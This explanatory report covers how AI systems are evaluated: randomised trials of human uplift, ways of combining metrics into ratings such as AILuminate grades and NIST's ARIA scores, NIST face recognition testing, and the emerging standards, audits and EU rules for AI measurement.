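Monitoring can show that people who use an assistant do better work, but it cannot easily show that the assistant is the reason. Suppose the tax office offers its staff an assistant, and those who accept it handle 12 cases a day while the rest handle nine. If those who accepted it were already handling 12, the assistant has not increased their output. In a randomised trial, access is assigned by chance, so the two groups differ in skill and enthusiasm only by luck, and a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the access.

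Researchers call the improvement that AI brings to people's performance "uplift". On 24 November 2026 NIST released a first public draft on how to evaluate it, SP 2400-801, with comments open until 22 February. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses the term for any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help to people who want to cause harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. A common vocabulary would help, because "no uplift" may mean different things in different reports.

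The answers matter because such trials increasingly inform decisions about deploying and governing the most advanced models, as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model that describes a laboratory procedure perfectly may not enable a novice to carry it out, so a test of the model alone can overstate both the danger and the benefits.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' accuracy on medical cases was a very poor forecast of how well people would do when using them. The trial gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned them to use one of three models or, as a control, a source of their own choice. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less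 than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group. Neither medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

People's own impressions can mislead too. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards the programmers believed it had saved them 20 per cent of their time. We can infer little from the result about current tools, because the trial used those of early 2025. But the programmers' mistaken belief shows why a survey of satisfied users is weak evidence of uplift.

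Randomisation does not protect a trial from every error. Members of the control group may use AI in secret. If a share $u_T$ of the group with access uses it, a share $u_C$ of the control group does too, and the benefit is the same for everyone, then

$$\text{measured difference} = (u_T - u_C) \times \text{true effect}.$$

If using AI has a true effect of 20 percentage points, but 90 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other use it, a trial would show a difference of only 13 points. An evaluator who has logged everyone's use can correct for this. It is harder to correct for people who refuse to work without AI. When METR repeated its trial with newer tools, some programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

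Colleagues also share what they learn. To keep that sharing within each group, the tax office could assign whole offices to each group, but people in the same office tend to perform alike. With 20 offices of ten people and a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues' results, 200 participants provide about as much information as 71 independent ones.

Small trials can make AI look harmless. If 75 people attempt a task with AI and 75 without it, and 20 per cent of each group succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −13 to 13 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, a trial needs about 290 people per group at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which raises the requirement to about 490 per group. Researchers could hardly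 recruit that many people for trials of laboratory work, so their reports should give the largest uplift that the data do not rule out.

The results of even a large, well-run trial apply only to the people, tasks and model it tested. Students may do worse than trained chemists, and an hour-long exercise may leave out the planning and repeated failure of a real project. People can also score higher on speed while reasoning less well. The model may change during the trial unless the researchers fix its version, and a fixed version may be out of date by the time they publish. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked on such trials, and describe standard libraries of tasks and versioned testing infrastructure as emerging solutions. With both, another team could repeat the trial on a newer model, but would still need a new control group because people's skill with AI also changes.

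## Combining many measurements into one rating

By now the tax office could have dozens of figures for one chatbot, from its calibration error to the share of answers that staff judge correct, but it only has to decide whether to buy the chatbot. *AILuminate* (2025), the technical paper on a safety benchmark of the same name, justifies its single overall grade on the grounds that people without technical training have to make yes-or-no decisions about releasing a system, buying it or permitting its use. At the benchmark's launch, Peter Mattson of MLCommons, the nonprofit that runs it, described grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). A single rating also helps regulators, because a legal threshold is easier to write for one number than for 30.

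### Weights, scales and offsets

Suppose chatbot P scores 95 for accuracy, 90 for robustness and 40 for privacy, all out of 100, while chatbot Q scores 72 on all three. Which is better depends on the rule that combines the scores.

| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 75 | 72 |
| Mean with half the weight on privacy | 66 | 72 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 70 | 72 |
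| Lowest score | 40 | 72 |

An ordinary mean lets a strength offset a weakness point for point. If accuracy and robustness share the remaining weight equally, P ranks first as long as privacy has less than 39 per cent of the weight. The geometric mean makes a very low score harder to offset, and the lowest-score rule allows no offsetting. Testing cannot settle which rule is right, because that depends on whether better advice for most taxpayers makes up for leaking the records of a few.

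Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent studies in which training techniques meant to improve one dimension of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. An average score across these dimensions could therefore stay the same or rise even if one of them fell sharply.

The scale used for each metric affects how much that metric counts in the overall rating. Evaluators often rescale each metric so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 100. If P and Q are the only candidates, P then wins by 67 to 33. If a third chatbot enters with 30 for accuracy, 30 for robustness and 60 for privacy, Q wins by 78 to 67. The third chatbot scores so low on accuracy and robustness that the gap between P and Q on those metrics now covers only part of the scale, while their gap on privacy still covers all of it.

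Averaging letter grades also requires a numeric scale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six domains, including current harms and existential safety, and converts each letter to a number, as American schools do. With the usual values of 4 for an A and 0 for an F, a company with five As and an F for existential safety would average 3.3, a B+.

Some indexes set their weights statistically. Epoch AI's capabilities index, for example, gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. That makes sense for measuring general ability but could be dangerous in a rating of trustworthiness. If 49 of 50 chatbots pass a test for leaking tax records, the test barely distinguishes between them and could get little weight, yet the one failure may matter more to the tax office than any other result.

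### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to combine very different kinds of evidence in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the report of November 2025, explain. The applications were chatbots for one or more of three scenarios, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

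- TV Spoilers: discuss a series without giving away the plot (a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information).
- Meal Planner: suggest food that respects the user's diet (a stand-in for failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias).
- Pathfinder: help plan a trip without inventing facts (a stand-in for confident falsehoods).

NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts (model testing), with people trying to make them break their rules (red teaming), and with people using them for ordinary purposes (field testing). Seven annotators labelled a total of 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. An application broke a rule if it released forbidden content or withheld permitted content, so it could not pass by refusing every request.

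The Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) turns these labels and answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The table shows the scores that NIST (2025) published for Application C, a meal planner.

| Kind of testing | Annotators' labels | Users' perceptions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 6.30 | none | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
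| Overall | | | 6.30 |

The reported scores can be recalculated from their components. For the scripted prompts, annotators' answers to five questions gave risk scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, with a mean of 6.30. The red-teaming score is the mean of 3.74 and 3.05, and the field-testing score is the mean of 3.56 and 2.03. The overall score is the highest of the three, 6.30. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the method by members of the NIST team, confirms that the pilot used a maximum at the top level and means below it, with medians in parts of the field testing.

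A mean at the top would have given a much lower overall score:

$$\max(6.30,\ 3.39,\ 2.80) = 6.30, \qquad \frac{6.30 + 3.39 + 2.80}{3} = 4.16.$$

Taking the maximum stops good results in field testing from offsetting bad ones elsewhere, which suits a cautious regulator. But the developer could then cut the red-teaming risk to zero without changing the overall score. The maximum also tends to select scores inflated by measurement error, as does a capability index that keeps each model's best result. If the three true risks were equal and the measurements had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum would be about 0.8 points too high on average.

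Application C may be such a case. The list of scripted prompts for meal planners has only eight entries, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores come from small samples. They suggest three explanations for the gap between the results of scripted prompts and field testing: users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle automated single prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. Each explanation would call for a different response, but a developer cannot tell from the overall score of 6.30 which is right.

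Choices at lower levels of the rating can matter as much. Application B, which discussed TV series, scored 4.29 overall because of its field testing. Its five field-testing scores for users' perceptions were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, and NIST took the median, 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered the field-testing score to 3.46 and the overall score to 3.55, the figure from red teaming. The median would still have been 5.00 if the score for revealing spoilers had been 10, the worst possible, instead of 0.

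Converting answers to a common scale requires another judgement. Field testers rated their agreement with a statement that the application had given them forbidden or false information, choosing one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The published scores are consistent with converting these answers to 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10. A tester who chose "disagree", and so reported no problem, would add a risk of 3.33.

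NIST warns that comparisons between applications in its table are not meaningful, because each did a different task. For example, the travel planner's overall score of 2.88 does not show that it is safer than the meal planner. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for uncertainty. The pilot's scores also cover only one of NIST's seven characteristics, "valid and reliable", so they do not rate overall trustworthiness. NIST plans to explore weights and to carry uncertainty through the calculation. In September 2026 it published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind. NIST's presentation *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed for oversight, reporting or certification.

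### Measurement trees

Greenberg and colleagues call the structure behind CoRIx a measurement tree. Its leaves are individual answers and labels. Each node above them has a name, such as "red teaming", and a rule for summarising the nodes below it. Rules can differ between nodes, and a node can have weights. Anyone who doubts the figure at the top can trace it back to the answers that produced it.

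Two trees can be compared if they have the same shape and the same rules. Where higher scores mean more risk, system 1 ranks at least as well as system 2 only if its score is no higher at any node:

$$T_1 \preceq T_2 \iff f_k(T_1) \le f_k(T_2) \ \text{ for every node } k.$$

This is a partial ordering, which means that some pairs have no order. Take three invented meal planners that went through identical tests.

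| System | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.7 | 6 |

If the scores below these follow the same pattern, D ranks above E. F is not ranked against either, because it is better in two kinds of testing and worse in the third. Ranking by the mean would put F first and ranking by the maximum would put it last, so leaving it unranked shows a buyer that the choice depends on how much red teaming matters to them. Unlike on many leaderboards, adding another system cannot change the order of D and E.

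However, the method can rank very few pairs of systems when the tree is large. Application C's tree has scores for 27 separate questions. If two equally good systems differed at random and independently on each question, one would beat the other on all 27 in only about one in 67 million pairs. Real scores are correlated, so this would happen more often, but a difference of 0.01 on a single question is still enough to leave a pair unranked. Until the method accounts for uncertainty, Greenberg and colleagues consider it better suited to describing systems than to comparing them.

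### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate always produces a grade. It sends a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and a panel of AI models judges whether each response violates a written standard. The grade depends mainly on the ratio

$$S^* = \frac{\text{percentage of the system's responses that violate the standard}}{\text{the same percentage for the reference system}}.$$

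MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. The last two columns show the violation rates that would earn each grade under two hypothetical references.

| Grade | Rule | Reference at 2% | Reference at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
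| Very Good | $S^*$ up to 0.5 | up to 1% | up to 0.35% |
| Good | $S^*$ between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 to 3% | 0.35 to 1.05% |
| Fair | $S^*$ from 1.5 to 3 | 3 to 6% | 1.05 to 2.1% |
| Poor | $S^*$ of 3 or more | 6% or more | 2.1% or more |

A chatbot with violations in 2.5 per cent of its responses would be rated Good against the first reference and Poor against the second, even if the chatbot itself had not changed. The benchmark's designers intended this and expect the standard to rise for everyone as small open models improve.

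Old grades do not change when that happens. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that each official score belongs to a particular release. Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, companies may compare only results from the same version and language, and must state both, along with the date they retrieved the grade. An old "Good" still describes how the system compared with the old reference. To compare it with a new "Good", a buyer needs a new test of the older system or, if only the reference has changed, at least the system's original violation rate.

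MLCommons gives two version numbers for its current safety benchmark. Its overview page, current in June 2026, lists v1.0, with results in English and French, while its FAQ calls it v1.1. A separate benchmark for jailbreaks is a v0.5 draft. In the English results, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. Google's Gemma 2 9b is Very Good in English but Good in French. That does not show that it is less safe in French, because the reference is scored separately in each language. The French page also lists three systems whose developers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results.

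In AILuminate's overall grade, good results on some hazards can offset bad results on others. Each of the 12 hazards has the same number of prompts, so each has equal weight. If a chatbot never violated the standard on 11 hazards but helped with weapons of mass destruction in 12 per cent of the prompts on that hazard, its overall violation rate would be 1 per cent. If the reference's overall rate was 2 per cent, the chatbot's grade would be Very Good. AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, and the chatbot's grade for weapons would be Poor if the reference's rate on that hazard was also about 2 per cent.

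Errors by the AI judges are the largest known source of uncertainty, and the resulting range can span several grades. The designers chose judges that rarely miss a violation, which makes them flag many acceptable responses. They argue that these false alarms largely cancel out because they also occur for the reference, but the cancellation is incomplete, and every system is pushed towards the middle grade. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 3 per cent of acceptable responses and miss 5 per cent of violations. If the reference's true rate is 2 per cent and a chatbot's is 1 per cent, the measured rates are 4.8 and 3.9 per cent. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chatbot gets a Good instead of a Very Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 6 per cent would get a Fair instead of a Poor.

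As on other safety tests, a chatbot that refused everything could score well, though MLCommons considers such systems outliers. The grade also covers only naive or moderately skilled users. Stanford HAI reports that safety fell in every model tested when testers used jailbreaks.

MLCommons (2026) expects the prompts to become less useful over time and plans to replace them when statistics show that they no longer distinguish between systems. It notes that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity in BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, when the median of 26 benchmarks was 5. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) names AILuminate's predecessor as BenchRisk's inspiration and takes many of its failure modes from the work on AILuminate. The high score may partly reflect that AILuminate's designers had already tried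 to fix those problems.

### Profiles without a total

An evaluator could avoid many of these problems by publishing a profile, which gives a separate score for each property and no total. A hospital and a games company could then apply their own weights, and 11 successes could not hide a failure on weapons. Profiles are also more useful when the tests change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how an independent tester calculates its index, lists nine current components and 14 "legacy" evaluations. When components change, the old and new totals are no longer comparable, but a reader with the separate scores can still compare systems on any test run on both.

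The usual reply is that users will calculate their own totals badly. A journalist on deadline will probably average whatever is in the table. If a profile has five measures of accuracy and one of privacy, that average gives privacy a sixth of the weight, though nobody chose that weight. MLCommons seems to accept that it cannot prevent this. It lets users combine results from several of its benchmarks but does not endorse the composite. Anyone who publishes one must cite each official score and describe the method.

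People can still rank systems when an evaluator withholds a total. But the evaluator's own weights may not suit a particular buyer, and an official total may discourage buyers from looking further. An evaluator can help by publishing the profile together with the totals that several plausible sets of weights would produce. If one system has the best total under every set, a buyer does not need to choose among the sets.

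The tax office could make much of its decision by setting minimum scores for the properties it cannot trade away. If it requires at least 60 for privacy, P is ruled out before anyone calculates a total. If it sets no minimum, its officials have to decide whether privacy deserves more than 39 per cent of the weight, and they are better placed to judge that than the people who ran the tests.

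## What standards bodies and measurement programmes provide

A minimum privacy score of 60 is of little use to the tax office if each supplier measures privacy differently, and one buyer can rarely make suppliers agree on a method. Standards bodies and public testing programmes can help by supplying shared vocabulary, written test methods, hidden test data, comparisons between laboratories and checks on the testers. NIST has done such work since the late 1960s, when it began to evaluate automated fingerprint systems. It has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*.

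### Face recognition tests

NIST's clearest success is its testing of face recognition, which began in 2000. In the one-to-many test, a program searches a gallery of known people for the person in a new photograph. It gives each candidate a similarity score and returns those with the highest scores.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports results for 203 programs from 51 companies and one university. Developers sent NIST compiled software that accepted a standard set of commands, without disclosing how it worked. NIST ran the software on its own computers, using photographs most of which it did not share with developers. The main collection held 26.6 million police portraits of 12.3 million people.

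NIST measured two kinds of error. A miss is a search for someone in the gallery that fails to return them. A false positive is a search for someone outside the gallery that returns a candidate. The operator sets a threshold, the lowest similarity score that counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate. With no threshold, the program always returns candidates, so the false positive rate is 100 per cent. That is acceptable if a detective will check every candidate, but it makes the program useless for an automatic gate.

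The tests were large enough to measure very small error rates. The lowest miss rate was 0.038 per cent, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.03 to 0.05 per cent. By contrast, a chatbot that answered all of the tax office's 200 questions correctly could still have a failure rate of 1.5 per cent.

The table gives miss rates, in per cent, for two leading programs that searched a gallery of 12 million people with no threshold.

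| Photographs in the gallery | What counts as a miss | NEC | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of each person's | Person not among the first 50 candidates | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| All of each person's | Person not the first candidate | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Latest only | Person not among the first 50 candidates | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Latest only, faulty images removed | Person not among the first 50 candidates | 0.08 | 0.09 |

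A detective who reviews 50 candidates would miss fewer people with Microsoft's program, while a clerk who looks only at the first would miss fewer with NEC's. The last two rows show the effect of errors in the test. Some misses occurred because a clerk had recorded the wrong identity, or because the image showed a side view or no face. Without those images, both miss rates fell by more than half and the order of the programs reversed, although the remaining gap could be due to chance.

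NIST also had to stop developers from learning about the hidden photographs through their scores. If developers could submit a new program every day, they could try small changes and keep whichever scored best. Partly for this reason, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) limits them to one submission every four months. If a program tried to contact an outside server, NIST would stop all of the developer's tests and delete the developer's reports.

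These tests recorded a great deal of progress. In 2018, programs from at least 30 developers beat the best program of late 2013. By March 2025, the lowest error rate against 12 million mugshots was 0.07 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. But mugshots, the easiest photographs, had stopped revealing much improvement, as happens with the questions in a chatbot benchmark. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk given a month later by a developer of such programs, described mugshot accuracy as largely unchanged for three years. Over the same period, error rates on visa and border photographs fell by a factor of about 1.5.

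A low average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 programs and found that the accuracy of most of them varied across demographic groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives a recent example from a test that compares two photographs at a time. At one fixed threshold, a program wrongly matched different men aged 20 to 35 in about one in 24,000 comparisons when the men were born in Poland, and in about one in 1,550 when they were born in Ghana. An airport that relied on the average could get far more false matches than it expected, depending on who its passengers were.

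### What general-purpose AI lacks

Face recognition is easier to test than a tax chatbot. A face recognition program has one task and returns a list of people with scores, whereas a chatbot can receive any question and phrase its answer in many ways. Police records show whether two photographs are of the same person, apart from clerical errors, but experts can disagree about whether a piece of tax advice was misleading. Police also produce new photographs in their ordinary work, so NIST's test material resembles the photographs that the programs will process in use, while most chatbot benchmarks consist of questions written for the test.

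NIST controlled the test conditions too. Every program used the same interface, so no developer could gain an advantage by tuning a test harness better than the others. The software could not change during the test or send the photographs elsewhere. But companies usually run their best chatbots on their own servers, so asking a hidden question reveals it to the company. The company may promise not to store the question, but the tester has no easy way to check.

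Some narrower AI systems meet these conditions. The tax office's message sorter has one task and a short list of possible labels, and taxpayers send new messages every day. The office could test it much as NIST tests face recognition, if experts label the messages and the office doesn't share them with suppliers.

### Shared vocabulary

ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard from 2023, extends an older software quality model to AI systems. It adds and defines characteristics such as robustness, transparency and user controllability. Shared definitions help with validity because a tester can compare a metric with the published definition of what it is meant to measure. They also help with stability, since two reports that cite the same edition at least start from the same definitions.

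The standard's definitions do not determine the metric. For example, the standard defines robustness, roughly, as a system's ability to stay as correct as usual in any circumstances. One laboratory could test this with misspelled text and another with ten-page letters. Both could cite the standard, but their scores would not be comparable.

NIST's Metrology Center is an online catalogue of metrics and methods. Each entry has a short definition, references, and the trustworthiness characteristics and stages of a system's life to which it applies. Anyone may propose an entry, and the review is public. The catalogue has two metrics called "attack success rate". The privacy metric is the share of test cases in which an attacker correctly links a person to their identity or sensitive attributes, and the security metric is the share of manipulated inputs that a system misclassifies. A supplier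 that reports an attack success rate of 5 per cent therefore needs to say which metric it used.

NIST warns that a listing is not an endorsement and does not mean a metric suits any particular use. For example, the catalogue tags ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, as relevant to whether a system is "valid and reliable", but a high score on puzzles is weak evidence that a chatbot gives valid tax advice. The tags also do not fully match NIST's own framework, since one of them, "Accurate & Bias-Managed", is not among its seven characteristics.

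### Written test methods

Three government institutes got different scores from one model partly because they prompted it and extracted its answers differently. A written method can settle such choices in advance. In January 2026 NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft for one common kind of test, benchmarks graded automatically by a program or another model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics.

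In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It builds on the NIST draft and addresses outside evaluators in particular.

The network treats grading and test conditions as separate parts of comparability. Evaluators should always grade answers with the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their aim, because a model may appear less capable than it is when tested with a prompt that suits another model. Evaluators should keep full records of each run, including the model's version and the company that hosted it, and number each version of the test. Later evaluators can then tell whether a score changed because the model improved or because the test changed.

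The network's most specific recommendation is to use two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. This protects validity, because prompts tuned on the same questions that produce the final score may work only on those questions.

Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. If the tax office kept 50 of its 200 questions for the final score and a chatbot got 75 per cent of them right, the standard error would be 6.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 if it used all 200. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

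The guidance deals mostly with what a model can do. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave (such as whether it is honest), of safeguards, and of how AI changes people's performance. It also excludes how to interpret results and most matters specific to agents. Much of trustworthiness lies in those areas. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Taxpayers also use a complete product with its own filters and search tools, not a bare model. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) makes this point. UK AISI had earlier described the best way to test whole systems as an open question.

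Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), addresses whole systems. It was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October 2026. The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment to fit an organisation's own goals. The resulting "TEVV-Athlon" is a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. A hospital and a tax office could each build an assessment that reflects its own work, which should make the results more valid for each. But the more each organisation customises its assessment, the harder it is to compare their results. Two tax offices could avoid this by agreeing to run a few events in the same way.

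ISO and the IEC are writing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, explains how to apply international software testing standards to AI systems. Such standards help testers plan, document and repeat their work, but they do not supply test questions or set a pass mark. Under the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, each organisation likewise sets its own targets.

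### Hidden test data

A written test method cannot stop developers from training on published test questions. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps its test data hidden, as NIST's face recognition tests do. Outside organisations contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model on the same data with the same metrics. NIST plans to publish the results with measures of uncertainty.

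The programme started with results from one model and three tests, which cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks and datasets but has set no dates for expansion, which will depend on its capacity and how many organisations take part.

Hiding the data limits contamination, which improves validity and comparisons over time, but it doesn't widen the range of tasks a test covers. NIST cautions that results on AITE's tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new data and tasks. The tax office would learn almost nothing about its chatbot from a high score on genomic data. It would benefit more from contributing a set of past enquiries, with personal details removed, and letting NIST test several suppliers' models on them.

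### Comparisons between laboratories

When several laboratories test the same system, they can find out how much of a score depends on who measured it. ISO 5725, a series of standards on the accuracy of measurement methods, splits the variation as follows:

$$s_R^2 = s_L^2 + s_r^2.$$

Here $s_r$ is the standard deviation of repeated results within one laboratory, $s_L$ is the standard deviation between laboratories, and $s_R$ combines the two.

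Suppose five laboratories each test the same chatbot once and report 72, 75, 76, 77 and 80 per cent. The standard deviation, $s_R$, is 2.9 points. If repeated tests in the same laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation between laboratories, $s_L$, is 2.7. Two results from the same laboratory should then differ by less than about 3 points 95 per cent of the time, but two results from different laboratories could differ by 8. A 6-point lead for one chatbot over another is therefore weak evidence that it is better if different laboratories tested them.

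Such comparisons improve stability but provide little evidence of validity, because laboratories that use the same faulty answer key can agree perfectly on wrong results.

Before a full face recognition test, NIST runs the developer's program on sample photographs and checks that the outputs are identical to those the developer got. Such an exact check is rarely possible with chatbots, and the joint tests by the network's members have been occasional and limited to a few models. In its guidance, the network suggests an easier substitute, comparing early results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This catches faults in the test software, but it can also bias results towards the developer's figures if evaluators look for mistakes only when their results disagree with those figures.

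### Accreditation and auditors

Accreditation is a formal check that a tester is competent. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory must show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate its measurement uncertainty and monitor the quality of its results, for example through comparisons with other laboratories. Accreditation could catch an AI tester who reports no error bars or never checks an AI judge against human ratings. But an accreditor needs an accepted method to assess the laboratory against, and none exists for properties such as honesty.

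A company can also get its AI management certified under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the organisations that issue these certificates. The certificate shows that the company has procedures for managing risks and follows them, but it does not include a score for any of the company's models.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors who start work before these standards are issued will have to choose their own criteria, so their first findings may be hard to compare.

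This timetable is reasonable if the standards come on time, because an auditor needs several weeks to get access to records and staff and can do that before the standards arrive. But internal controls are a company's procedures for checking its own work, so an auditor could find that the company ran every test it promised without establishing that any of the tests was valid.

### European law without finished standards

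Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no numerical thresholds. Article 15(2) instead tells the European Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In the instructions for use, providers must state their system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. Until there is a common method, each provider can choose the metric that makes its own product look best.

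Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to produce such standards for AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and later aimed for the end of 2026.

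Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Because of the delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until standards and other support were available, with final deadlines of December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU has moved faster on general-purpose models, where it relies on a voluntary code of practice. According to the network's guidance, the code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. These requirements are close to the two tests of a good metric, but developers still have to work out how to meet them.

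### What critics and defenders say

Critics object that these documents mostly describe processes and rarely set thresholds. A supplier can define its construct, record its settings, report its error bars and still sell a chatbot that gives wrong advice one time in five. Defenders can reply that no single threshold would suit every use, and NIST's face recognition tests support this reply. Grother notes that the tests are not meant to certify products or make purchasing decisions, and that a system's owner sets its threshold to suit a policy. The tests still often influence what governments and companies buy, according to Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards facial recognition oversight*.

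This reply works only if buyers get comparable numbers that they can judge against their own thresholds. NIST's face recognition tests supply such numbers, but most AI standards do not.

Standards also take years to write. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report commissioned by NIST, observes that standards will often come after a technology is deployed, particularly with generative AI. A detailed method for testing chatbots might be out of date by the time a committee approves it. But a definition of construct validity or a rule for reporting uncertainty still applies when a new model appears, so committees can still usefully standardise the parts of measurement that change least. Testing programmes can also supply methods for later standards, as when some of the methods from NIST's face recognition tests became part of ISO/IEC 19795-1, a standard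 for testing biometric systems.

Critics also complain about secrecy. The US government has had a framework for testing leading models before their release since August 2026, but has not published it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose details. Some secrecy is justified because it limits contamination and because some test material could help people build weapons. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute in the international network recommends as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for such material. NIST has shown that secrecy and transparency are compatible by withholding its photographs while publishing its metrics, rules and error rates.

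Hardly anyone has measured whether standards make AI systems more trustworthy. Lane reports that no formal or shared method exists for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. She also cites a NIST finding that relatively few projects in the main ISO/IEC committee on AI have focused on measurement, and that none addressed monitoring AI's effects on society.

It is hard to separate the effect of a standard from everything else that changes. Suppose chatbots' serious errors fall from 10 to 6 per million answers at companies that adopt a testing standard, and from 14 to 10 over the same period at companies that don't. The standard may have had no effect, since the adopters could have been more careful from the start and better models could have helped both groups equally. To detect this, an evaluator has to choose a comparison group and record both groups' error rates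 before the standard takes effect.

Lane argues that standards could give developers and buyers common terms, let them compare systems, and give smaller companies practices they could not afford to develop alone. Standards can also do harm, for instance when governments use them to keep foreign competitors out of a market. Full evaluations of their effects can be costly, though studies that use existing data can be fairly cheap. Lane cites a proposed US programme of shared AI research resources for which a task force recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation. That was just over 1 per cent of the proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.
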